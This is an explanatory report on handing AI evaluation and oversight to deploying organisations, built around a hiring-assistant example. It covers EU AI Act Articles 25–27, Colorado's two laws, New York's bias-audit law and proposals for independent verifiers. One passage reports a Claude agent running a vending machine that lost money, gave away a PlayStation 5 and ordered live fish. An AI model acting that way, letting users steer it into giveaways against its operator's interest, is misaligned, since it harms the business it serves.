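# Delegating AI evaluation and oversight to deployers

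## What is handed to deployers, and why?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A hospital, bank, employer or government agency licenses a system from a software company, which has often built its product on another firm's model. Somebody has to find out whether the system works where people use it, monitor it, and step in when it goes wrong. Delegating evaluation and oversight to deployers means leaving some or all of that work to the organisation that uses the system.

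Many organisations are in that position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Laws, sales contracts and product designs leave some of the checking to deployers, and researchers, vendors and officials disagree about how much of it deployers can do.

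### The companies behind one hiring assistant

Suppose an employer wants help sorting job applications. One company, a developer, trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and is used in many products. A software company uses the model to build a screening product that reads CVs, scores them against a job description and ranks the applicants. The software company is also a developer, and because it builds on another company's model, it is a downstream developer. The employer is the deployer. It licenses the product, writes the job descriptions and sets the minimum score an application needs to go further. An auditing firm that evaluates the product but did not build or deploy it is a third-party tester.

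Real supply chains are more complicated. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems that combine CV parsers, ranking algorithms, scoring models and filtering thresholds from several vendors, while job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that an auditor would need. They report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources.

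The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses slightly different terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by these definitions, treats any organisation that runs a system on other people, including an employer, as the deployer. In the hiring example, the employer is therefore the deployer, the software company is the system provider and the model company is the model provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the same three roles in the Act. Hiring is also one of the Act's high-risk categories, which carry its heaviest duties. An employer that substantially modifies the model for its own purposes may also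 become a provider and take on both sets of obligations.

"Operator" is the word most likely to mislead. In AI companies' policies, an operator is a business that builds on their models. Here that is the software company, or the employer if it builds its own tool directly on the model. The EU AI Act uses the word for any party in the supply chain, so the model company is an operator too.

### Testing, watching and stepping in

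Evaluation is systematic testing of what a system does, how well it does it, and what harms it causes. Before using the hiring assistant, the employer might run last year's applications through it and compare how often different groups get past the cut-off. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, the employer has to show that the selection procedure is job-related and a business necessity.

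Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. With the cut-off at 60 points, 50 men and 45 women go through, a ratio of 0.90, and the system passes. The employer then decides it has too many interviews and raises the cut-off to 80. Now 20 men and 12 women go through, a ratio of 0.60, and the system fails badly, even though the model and the scores haven't changed. A test by the software company at 60 points would have been accurate, but of no use to this employer once it raised the cut-off.

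A local evaluation is a test run by or for the deployer on its own data and in its own setting. Monitoring repeats this sort of measurement after the system has gone into use. It matters because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, vendors update parsers and retrain algorithms while employers adjust thresholds, so earlier results may no longer describe the current system. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) reports a March 2026 finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that testing before deployment has become steadily more sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remains underdeveloped.

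Human oversight, by contrast, consists of arrangements that let named people understand, question, override or stop the system. For example, a recruiter can open a rejected application and put it back in the pile. None of these activities can replace the others. A recruiter who looks at applications one at a time will probably never notice that women pass at 60 per cent of the rate of men, and a monthly chart of pass rates does not help an applicant whose CV the parser misread.

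### Three routes to the deployer

The most direct way to make deployers responsible for evaluation is to require it of them by law. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain annual bias audits, publish summaries and notify candidates. It places no duties on vendors, who, Sharma and Molamohammadi note, can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Older discrimination law has much the same effect without mentioning AI, because it is based on the assumption that the employer controls the whole hiring process. The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. In the United States, federal agencies also have duties as deployers. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires them to test high-impact AI in conditions that reflect real use, write impact assessments,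 have someone independent inside the agency review those assessments, and monitor the system afterwards.

Vendors and model companies can also hand oversight to deployers by contract, through a licence or usage policy that requires the customer to review outputs or keep a person in charge of certain decisions. But a contract can also prevent the customer from evaluating the system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that was about to license a generative AI platform when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiation, which suggests either that the school had more leverage than it expected or that the clause was boilerplate nobody had thought about. The school had scholars of AI governance and a standing AI committee, and a smaller customer might have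 missed the clause. By contrast, M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, requires federal agencies' contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation.

In the remaining route, work falls to the deployer by default because nobody upstream does it, as with agent platforms whose makers leave safeguards for customers to set up. In the hiring chain, the parser's vendor may test the parser and the ranking vendor may test the ranking, but the two are combined only at the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that much of the bias arises from this combination, because a parser that shows none in isolation can still contribute to discrimination once someone joins it to a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. Outside scrutiny of model companies does not replace the missing tests. Illinois, for instance, passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers,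 the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, but those audits concern catastrophic risks and will not examine whom an employer's hiring assistant turns away.

These routes can conflict. The law may require a New York employer to get an audit while its contracts give it no right to the information the auditor wants. The employer may also have been left with the problem by default, because each vendor tested only its own part.

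### The case for delegation

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a general-purpose model has no particular context, while fairness researchers broadly agree that whether a system is fair depends on its context. This makes it unclear what anyone can ask of the company that makes the model.

They object to having developers remove bias before release, because a correction that helps one use can harm another. For example, some American property deeds still contain old clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a house. A model can help find these clauses, but one trained never to produce racially discriminatory language may be useless for that job. They add that nobody yet understands well how training choices affect the finished product, so developers would not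 know how to meet a duty to guarantee fair outcomes.

They propose instead asking each party for information that only it can produce. Providers should study how their development decisions affect later fairness, and disclose whom they supply. Without that list, a provider and a deployer can each blame the other when a system discriminates. Deployers should disclose what the system is for, how it personalises its answers and, with privacy protections, which social groups its users belong to. They should also run evaluations before and after launch, on natural and artificial data, with testers from inside and outside the organisation. Raman and colleagues say explicitly that none of this absolves providers, who keep significant control and resources. Citing their argument to justify handing all the work to deployers misreads it.

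The point about context extends beyond fairness. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had one of its Claude models run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, the company improved the set-up, and the agent did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A single case proves little, but the developer's own trial did not predict the customer's result, and the most obvious difference was the people talking to the machine.

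A model company with a million business customers also cannot foresee and test every way they will use its model. The same model may screen job applicants at one firm and draft emails at another, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. The company can run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that benchmarks suit questions about immediate output, such as how often the system gives the most accurate answer. Judging whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work takes someone who can observe that work.

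Deployers can evaluate an AI system in use because they hold the logs, complaints, incident records and evidence of what staff do with its suggestions. They can also change the workflow when something looks wrong. In a trial described by Ho and colleagues, Colorado's labour department worked with the federal Department of Labor and a Stanford research group to randomise the use of a generative AI tool that helps staff establish facts in benefits claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results improved on the historical baseline, but comparison with a control group showed no time savings, the benefit everyone had expected. A developer's benchmark could not have revealed this, and a staff satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

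The weak spot in this argument is the assumption that organisations that could collect information about real-world use actually do. Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations often gather none, even where a developer deploys its own system.

### The case against

The most common objection is that deployers lack access. Employers often receive high-level summaries of the tools they buy and cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms, yet they carry the legal liability. Developers decide who can access their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that black-box access, where a tester sees only inputs and outputs, is not enough for many rigorous audits. Public bodies face the same problem. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside firm, FAST Enterprises, to extract data from its own algorithmic system. Kalkar and colleagues report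 that when the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency could not supply it credibly, completely or on time, which hampered later audits.

Lack of access to the system's internals hinders diagnosis more than detection. An employer can detect a gap in pass rates from its own records, without seeing inside the hiring assistant. Finding the cause is harder, since the fault could be in the parser, the ranking, the threshold or the way they combine, and repairing it may be impossible without the vendor. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the integrated system. If they are right, better disclosure to employers would help but would not be enough.

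Deployers may also lack the skill to evaluate AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Even large deployers may have few evaluators. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people but, according to Ho and colleagues, has fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation of any kind.

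An organisation that has bought a system, announced it and reorganised work around it also has reasons to want a favourable evaluation. An employer has a further reason, because rejected applicants could use any evidence of bias it finds in its own tool in a lawsuit. Ho and colleagues give an example from government. US Customs and Border Protection uses an automated system to pick out people and cargo that may be threats. The business case for maintaining it reports that the system is above target on every measure listed, such as uptime, the number of shipments examined, the value of narcotics seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. No measure covers accuracy or false positives, so even if everything in the document is true, a reader cannot tell whether the system picks out the right people.

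Developers also have a conflict of interest, usually a larger one than deployers have. Deployers' conflict of interest is therefore a poor reason to return the work to developers. It better supports bringing in a third party that neither sells the system nor has committed money to using it.

Repetition is perhaps the least discussed drawback of full delegation. If a thousand employers license the same product and its parser misreads foreign qualifications, one competent test by the vendor could find the defect. Under full delegation, each employer has to find it separately, most with fewer applications to examine than the vendor could assemble. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure on which every party in the supply chain depends, and notes that evaluators typically do not earn in proportion to the value others get from their measurements.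 An employer that pays for a careful test of the parser also benefits its competitors. Testing is worth repeating for the threshold and the applicant pool, because these differ from firm to firm.

Some harms are not visible to any single deployer. Raman and colleagues warn that when many organisations build on the same base model, the same person can face the same flawed inference in job applications, education and housing. Each deployer sees only one rejection, which may look ordinary. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose their customers largely because only someone who knows where the model is used could see the pattern.

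### Choosing who does the testing

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues), a January 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most systematic attempt to match evaluations to the right party. It is about who should design evaluations, which the writers distinguish from running them and interpreting the results, though they admit to some blurring between these tasks. They consider four arrangements, none of which has deployers design evaluations: government AI safety institutes could develop them alone, develop them jointly with contracted experts, or pay third parties to develop them (AI companies might also fund these third parties), or AI companies could develop them in-house.

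The memo's criteria about the risk are how specialised the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the evaluation is, and how well a candidate's incentives align with preventing the harm. Its criteria about the method are how much access to the model it takes, what it costs, what technical skill it needs, and how easily an outsider could verify that the evaluation works. Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable, then which of the capable parties would be quickest and most efficient, and which are independent enough given the stakes. If a capable party's interests diverge from the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell that the evaluation was defective, and how long that would take.

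Their worked examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks, so applying the scheme to a hiring assistant stretches it, but doing so is still useful. The employer knows the jobs and the applicants, needs no classified information, and can measure outcomes without special access to the model. It does less well on technical skill and badly on independence. The deciding criterion is the last one, whether an outsider could check the employer's work. An outsider probably couldn't if the employer invents its own measures, as with the border agency's targets, but could check the figures fairly easily if someone else has fixed the measure, the groups to compare and the records to keep. On these criteria, an employer could reasonably run a test, but it is doubtful that it should design one.

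### How the proposed split has changed since 2023

*AI Developers and Deployers*, published in March 2023 by the software trade association BSA, is an early statement of the software industry's position, from a time when the policy debate was mainly about those two parties. Its example is a bank that uses an AI system to sort loan applications. The developer knows about the training data and how certain features operate. The bank deals with the customers and approves or refuses the loans, so it is best placed to assess the fairness of its lending. BSA supported impact assessments by both developers and deployers for high-risk uses. Developers would record the system's intended purpose, known limitations, training data and testing before sale, and deployers would record their own purpose, notices to affected people, risks and any monitoring.

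In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, drew on public comments to make a nonbinding recommendation that both developers and deployers be held accountable. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, had urged regulators to focus on "operators", meaning those who deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about the effects on society. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) includes developers because they have privileged knowledge and make critical early decisions, and deployers because the way a system is used shapes its impact and some risks don't appear until after release. It also recommends that developers explain intended uses and that deployers report back refinements and actual effects.

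BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (9 June 2026) adds a third role, the integrator, for companies that build somebody else's model into an application, like the software company in the hiring example. BSA argues that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company", and it still considers the deployer "best positioned" to judge whether a use matches the system's intended purpose, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. This division suits BSA's members, who sell software, and it is also partly right, for the reasons that Raman and colleagues give. But BSA concedes that deployers typically lack direct insight into how a tool was trained, and that integrators usually cannot see the model's early development or its later use. If responsibilities should follow access to information, as BSA argues, then when deployers have to judge a system,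 someone else ought to be obliged to give them the information they need.

Ho and colleagues, legal scholars writing in 2026, would make that obligation part of the purchase. They want deployers to evaluate, and they think existing American law on performance measurement and procurement already lets public agencies require it. Because they worry about independence and money, they would have vendors carry much of the burden of proof through quality-assurance plans, bring in outside evaluators, and have Congress or the budget office declare "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety. They say private buyers should refuse such clauses and treat test suites and error analyses as part of the product. Much of this depends on bargaining power, and a forty-person firm buying a hiring assistant has almost none compared with the federal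 government.

The newest proposal, from Kalkar and colleagues in November 2026, would move part of the work to independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. These bodies would serve organisations that adopt AI as well as frontier companies, and the law would oblige developers to share information with a verifier examining a deployed system. Deployers would learn how the model performs in their own setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets. American legislation does little of this so far. Connecticut launched a pilot in May 2026 with up to five approved verifiers for AI systems. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations be officially designated as verifiers but does not require developers or deployers to use one.

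## What does the law require of deployers?

The EU AI Act gives organisations that use high-risk AI systems many duties, most of which are in *Article 26* (reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other sensitive uses. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made deployers run risk programmes, but replaced it in May 2026 before anyone had to comply. The European law and Colorado's new one contain many requirements about notices, records and human reviewers, but few that oblige an employer to find out whether its hiring assistant works.

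### Article 26, duty by duty

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and take technical and organisational measures to make sure that their staff do. If the vendor of a hiring assistant states that its scores are valid only for office jobs, the employer can't use them to choose warehouse staff. The instructions also set the terms for oversight and monitoring, so an employer's duties are heavier when the vendor's instructions are more detailed. Article 13, which governs what providers must tell deployers, ought to limit how vague the instructions can be.

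The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider indicates the oversight measures, and the deployer decides how to organise and staff them. For the hiring assistant, that probably means a recruiter who understands what goes into the score and can reinstate a rejected applicant without asking permission. Article 26 doesn't specify how many applications the recruiter should review, or how the employer would demonstrate the recruiter's competence. It also relies on the questionable assumption that a competent person in this position will notice mistakes.

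Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer controls its job descriptions and chooses which applicant files to feed in, but it has little control over what applicants write in their CVs. This duty is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring an evaluation, since an employer can hardly know whether its data are representative without examining them. But the duty covers only the input, and a faulty algorithm can rank applicants badly even when the data are good.

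A deployer must monitor the system's operation according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the rules for providers' own incident reports.

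The employer that raised its cut-off to 80 points, after which women passed at 60 per cent of the rate of men, will see the gap if it compares pass rates every month. It would then probably have to suspend the tool and notify the regulator. (If the instructions ruled out a cut-off of 80, it has instead broken the duty to follow them.) An employer that never compares pass rates has no particular reason to think anything is wrong and can keep using the tool. Article 26 sets no measure, frequency or threshold for monitoring, so whether that employer has failed to monitor depends largely on what the vendor's instructions required it to monitor. Deployers therefore have some incentive to monitor no more than the instructions require.

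Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may control few of the logs and so have to keep few. Six months is also short for a dispute about hiring. An applicant who learns after eight months that others had the same experience may find that the logs have been deleted, unless another law required the employer to keep them longer.

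Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of systems that make or assist decisions about people, including job applicants, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Article 86 also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Some deployers have lighter or heavier versions of these duties. A bank that complies with the internal-governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't. The heaviest duties fall on police forces that identify people from a distance after the event, for example by matching faces in recorded footage. To search for a suspect in this way, they need authorisation from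 a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. This is the only outside approval that Article 26 requires for using a system, and it isn't needed for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the match alone, and they must report annually on their use of these systems.

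### Who has to assess the impact on people's rights

Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private bodies may provide public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that buys the hiring assistant therefore has to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to screen the same number of applicants does not.

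The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has to develop. The deployer must update the assessment when something in it changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider carried out. Since July 2026, it may also include relevant parts of the impact assessment it has already done under data protection law.

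A council could fill in all of these headings without running any applications through the system. They require descriptions rather than measurements, and the part about risks draws on information from the provider. Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve affected groups and independent experts, who would probably provide most of the real scrutiny, but leaves this to the deployers' discretion. The exercise still has some value because, before the system goes live, someone at the council has to write down who might be harmed, and the regulator gets a document it can compare with what happened.

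### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, often without meaning to. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

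The easiest way for a deployer to become a provider by accident is to change a system's purpose. Suppose the office manager at a forty-person firm pastes CVs into the firm's general-purpose chatbot, which its maker never sold for recruitment, and asks for a ranking. The firm has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, which would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. It would then be responsible for the conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A software company would normally do this. The Act's text leaves unclear whether a few prompts amount to modifying a system's purpose, and many small firms would benefit from an answer.

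The company that first supplied the system is no longer its legal provider, but has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. But a supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker could therefore escape the obligation with a sentence in its terms of use, and the firm would have to meet a provider's duties without knowing the system as well as its maker does.

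Oddly, Article 25 gives testing access to deployers who become providers but not to those who remain deployers. An employer that uses the hiring assistant exactly as sold would find a list of failure modes just as useful, but it has to rely on the instructions and whatever it can negotiate. The software company and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply, but the employer isn't a party to that contract. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

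### Deployers must monitor, but they need not test

Under the Act, most evaluation takes place before a system reaches the deployer. Providers must ensure that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it or put it into service. According to the AI Act Service Desk, these requirements include risk management, logging, data governance and human oversight. Providers must also check for bias and monitor the system after sale. Deployers must monitor it too, but neither Article 26 nor Article 27 requires a local evaluation before use.

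This spares employers from repeating the vendor's tests, but it also means that nobody has to test the system on the employer's own applicants with its own cut-off, which only the employer can do. Elsewhere, New York City's bias-audit law and the US federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI go further and require deployers to obtain or carry out some testing.

The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation acknowledges that bias can result from what deployers do, and gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. A new Article 4a therefore lets deployers process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, but it does not oblige them to look for bias. In EU data protection law these categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer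 may well need this permission to compare ethnic groups, although it didn't need it to compare men with women.

To meet the conditions, the deployer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and record why. It must use strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access to the data. Read literally, that would let an employer test itself for ethnic bias but stop it from giving the data to a more independent auditing firm, although a lawyer could argue that a contractor working on the employer's behalf is not another party.

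Article 4a is already in force, so a deployer can start testing for bias now, but it expressly "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, while an employer that deploys one can lawfully choose not to if it is worried about what it might find.

### Softer training duties and later dates

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to help staff develop it and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators relaxed the duty because they considered it unsuitable for some kinds of organisation and especially burdensome for smaller ones.

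The softening of Article 4 should matter little for high-risk systems once Article 26 starts to apply in December 2027, because Article 26 requires trained and competent overseers. Until then, Article 4's softened duty is the only one in the AI Act that bears on the competence of a recruiter who uses a hiring assistant. Other law, such as discrimination and data protection law, applies throughout.

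The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply to hiring. It delayed Articles 25, 26 and 27 along with the requirements for providers. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

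The legislators justified the delay by arguing that the technical standards that help providers comply were unfinished, as was alternative guidance, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They thought keeping to the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates at least let deployers plan. William Fry, an Irish law firm, considers the justification defensible but thinks the delay sends providers and deployers a mixed signal, because they have more time to prepare for obligations that have not materially changed.

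The case for delay is stronger for providers than for deployers. An employer can keep logs, name an overseer and tell applicants that software is ranking them without a European standard. Monitoring would have been harder to start on time, because it depends on instructions that providers don't yet have to write. The legislators could have required notices and logs first, and the recital on the delay contains no separate reason for postponing them.

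Deployers were also still waiting for guidance in the summer of 2026. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was developing guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk and refer to future guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers.

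That classification matters to deployers because Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. A provider may conclude that a product made for a listed area, such as recruitment, poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, provided it documents the assessment. A law firm's commentary, Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A product that scores and ranks applicants would be unlikely to qualify, but one that only converts CVs into a common format might. If a provider wrongly treats its product as exempt, its customers may not realise that they have duties under Article 26.

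### Systems already on the market

Another rule could keep some deployers outside the Act long after 2027. Under Article 111, as reworded by the European Union's amending regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, a single sale before that date is enough to exempt later sales of the same type and model. A vendor that sells one copy of its hiring assistant in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it in 2029 or 2032 without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers all "operators", including deployers, so it seems to release the employer from Article 26 as well as the vendor from its duties before sale. The ban on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, still applies. Providers and deployers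 of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One objection is that the exemption rewards vendors for releasing products before the deadline and leaving them unchanged afterwards. Somebody rejected in 2030 by a system from 2027 needs a competent overseer as much as somebody rejected by a newer system, and the older system will have reached the market without the Act's checks. The exemption also favours established vendors over newcomers, who have to meet the full requirements from their first sale.

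Legislators said they wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the position of products already in circulation. It would be hard on vendors and their customers if a system that was lawful when sold became unlawful overnight. The exemption may not last long for much software, though. CERRE emphasises how often AI systems change, and a product retrained every few months will probably undergo a significant design change before long. Products that nobody maintains should therefore keep the exemption longest, although a regulator would want roughly the opposite.

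It also leaves employers unsure whether Article 26 applies to them. To find out, an employer would need to know when the vendor sold the first copy, what has changed since, and whether the changes count as significant. The vendor has most of that information.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required more of many private deployers than the EU does. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes wide-ranging requirements on notice, disclosure, risk mitigation and opt-outs for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state AI laws, lists provisions that have since been removed. These would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments, and would have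 given some legal protection to those that followed recognised risk-management frameworks. A private employer in Denver would have had to assess its hiring assistant every year, whereas Article 27 won't require an ordinary private employer in Paris to do so at all.

The act never took effect. A federal executive order singled it out as an example of excessive state regulation, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued. On 27 April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, according to the National Law Review. The governor approved a replacement on 14 May.

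Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine notes that xAI's pending challenge could delay it. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. This includes tools that rank or score applicants, but not tools that only summarise CVs for a human reader.

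An employer that uses such a tool must give notice in advance, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data the system used. The applicant can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer must keep records showing its compliance for at least three years after the decision, six times the EU's minimum for logs.

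Colorado defines human review in more detail than the EU defines oversight. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind the result. This review happens only when a rejected person asks for it, whereas Article 26 requires oversight whether or not anyone complains.

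The new law also requires developers to disclose intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data, and to tell deployers about material updates, so an employer should learn when its vendor has retrained the ranking algorithm. Developers must also give deployers instructions for monitoring, but the new law doesn't require deployers to monitor anything.

Much of health care and insurance is exempt from these rules or subject to modified ones. Health providers and insurers covered by the federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions, though they must still give patients a general notice and make some disclosures about financial assistance. Medical devices under federal oversight are also exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's own law on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business. A lender can use the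 notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

Business critics regarded the 2024 act as overreach. ColoradoBiz, a business magazine, calls the act's obligations "exceedingly broad" and describes the replacement as narrower, though still sweeping. There is a reasonable case for the change. A small employer has to guess how much testing a duty of reasonable care requires, whereas a notice and a 30-day deadline are easy to understand and for an official to check. Deployers can also end up copying their annual impact assessments from the year before. Discrimination remains illegal under existing state law, and the new act expressly provides that using an automated tool is no defence.

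The case for the 2024 act is that the people who receive notices can't see patterns. A woman rejected by the hiring assistant will learn that software ranked her and can ask a recruiter to look again, but neither step is likely to reveal a gap in pass rates. The 2024 act would have required the employer to assess the risk of discrimination, while the new act lets it wait for complaints. The records it must keep may not help much either, since the law's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes of mitigation changes, none of which would show pass rates.

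I find the second argument more convincing about detection, but nobody can settle the question from experience because Colorado replaced the 2024 duties before any deployer had to perform them.

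## What can deployers see, and which risks are beyond them?

The software company and the model company hold most of the information an employer would need to judge its hiring assistant. The employer has its own applicant records, but it would also want:

- test results, with enough detail about the method to tell whether they apply to its own jobs and applicants
- known limits, such as CV layouts that the parser often misreads
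- a version history, so that if rejections jump in March it can tell whether the applicants changed or the software did
- logs of what went in, what came out and what staff did next
- for an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps using other software, a trace of those steps and of the reasoning the model wrote down along the way.

A deployer usually gets the system's outputs, some of the logs and a high-level summary of the vendor's tests. Even an accurate summary can mislead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's advice on safety testing, which warns that results can change with details as small as the arrangement of the answer options. Anthropic also warns that single-question tests miss problems that build up over a conversation. An employer that hears only that a model scored 94 per cent on a benchmark can't tell whether the score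 is relevant to its recruiters' work.

### What developers must pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that want to build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. Developers must also keep the information up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

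Test results are not on that list. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must record their evaluations and results in separate documentation, but this goes to regulators on request, not to customers. The general duty to explain limitations should reveal some weaknesses, though developers may protect trade secrets. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

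These documents go to the software company, and an employer has no right to them unless it builds its own tool on the model. It should instead get the instructions for use that Article 13 requires for high-risk systems. These must cover the accuracy the provider measured, circumstances known to create risks, where appropriate the system's performance for particular groups, and how to collect and interpret logs. This is close to what an employer would ask for, but the requirement won't apply to hiring systems until December 2027.

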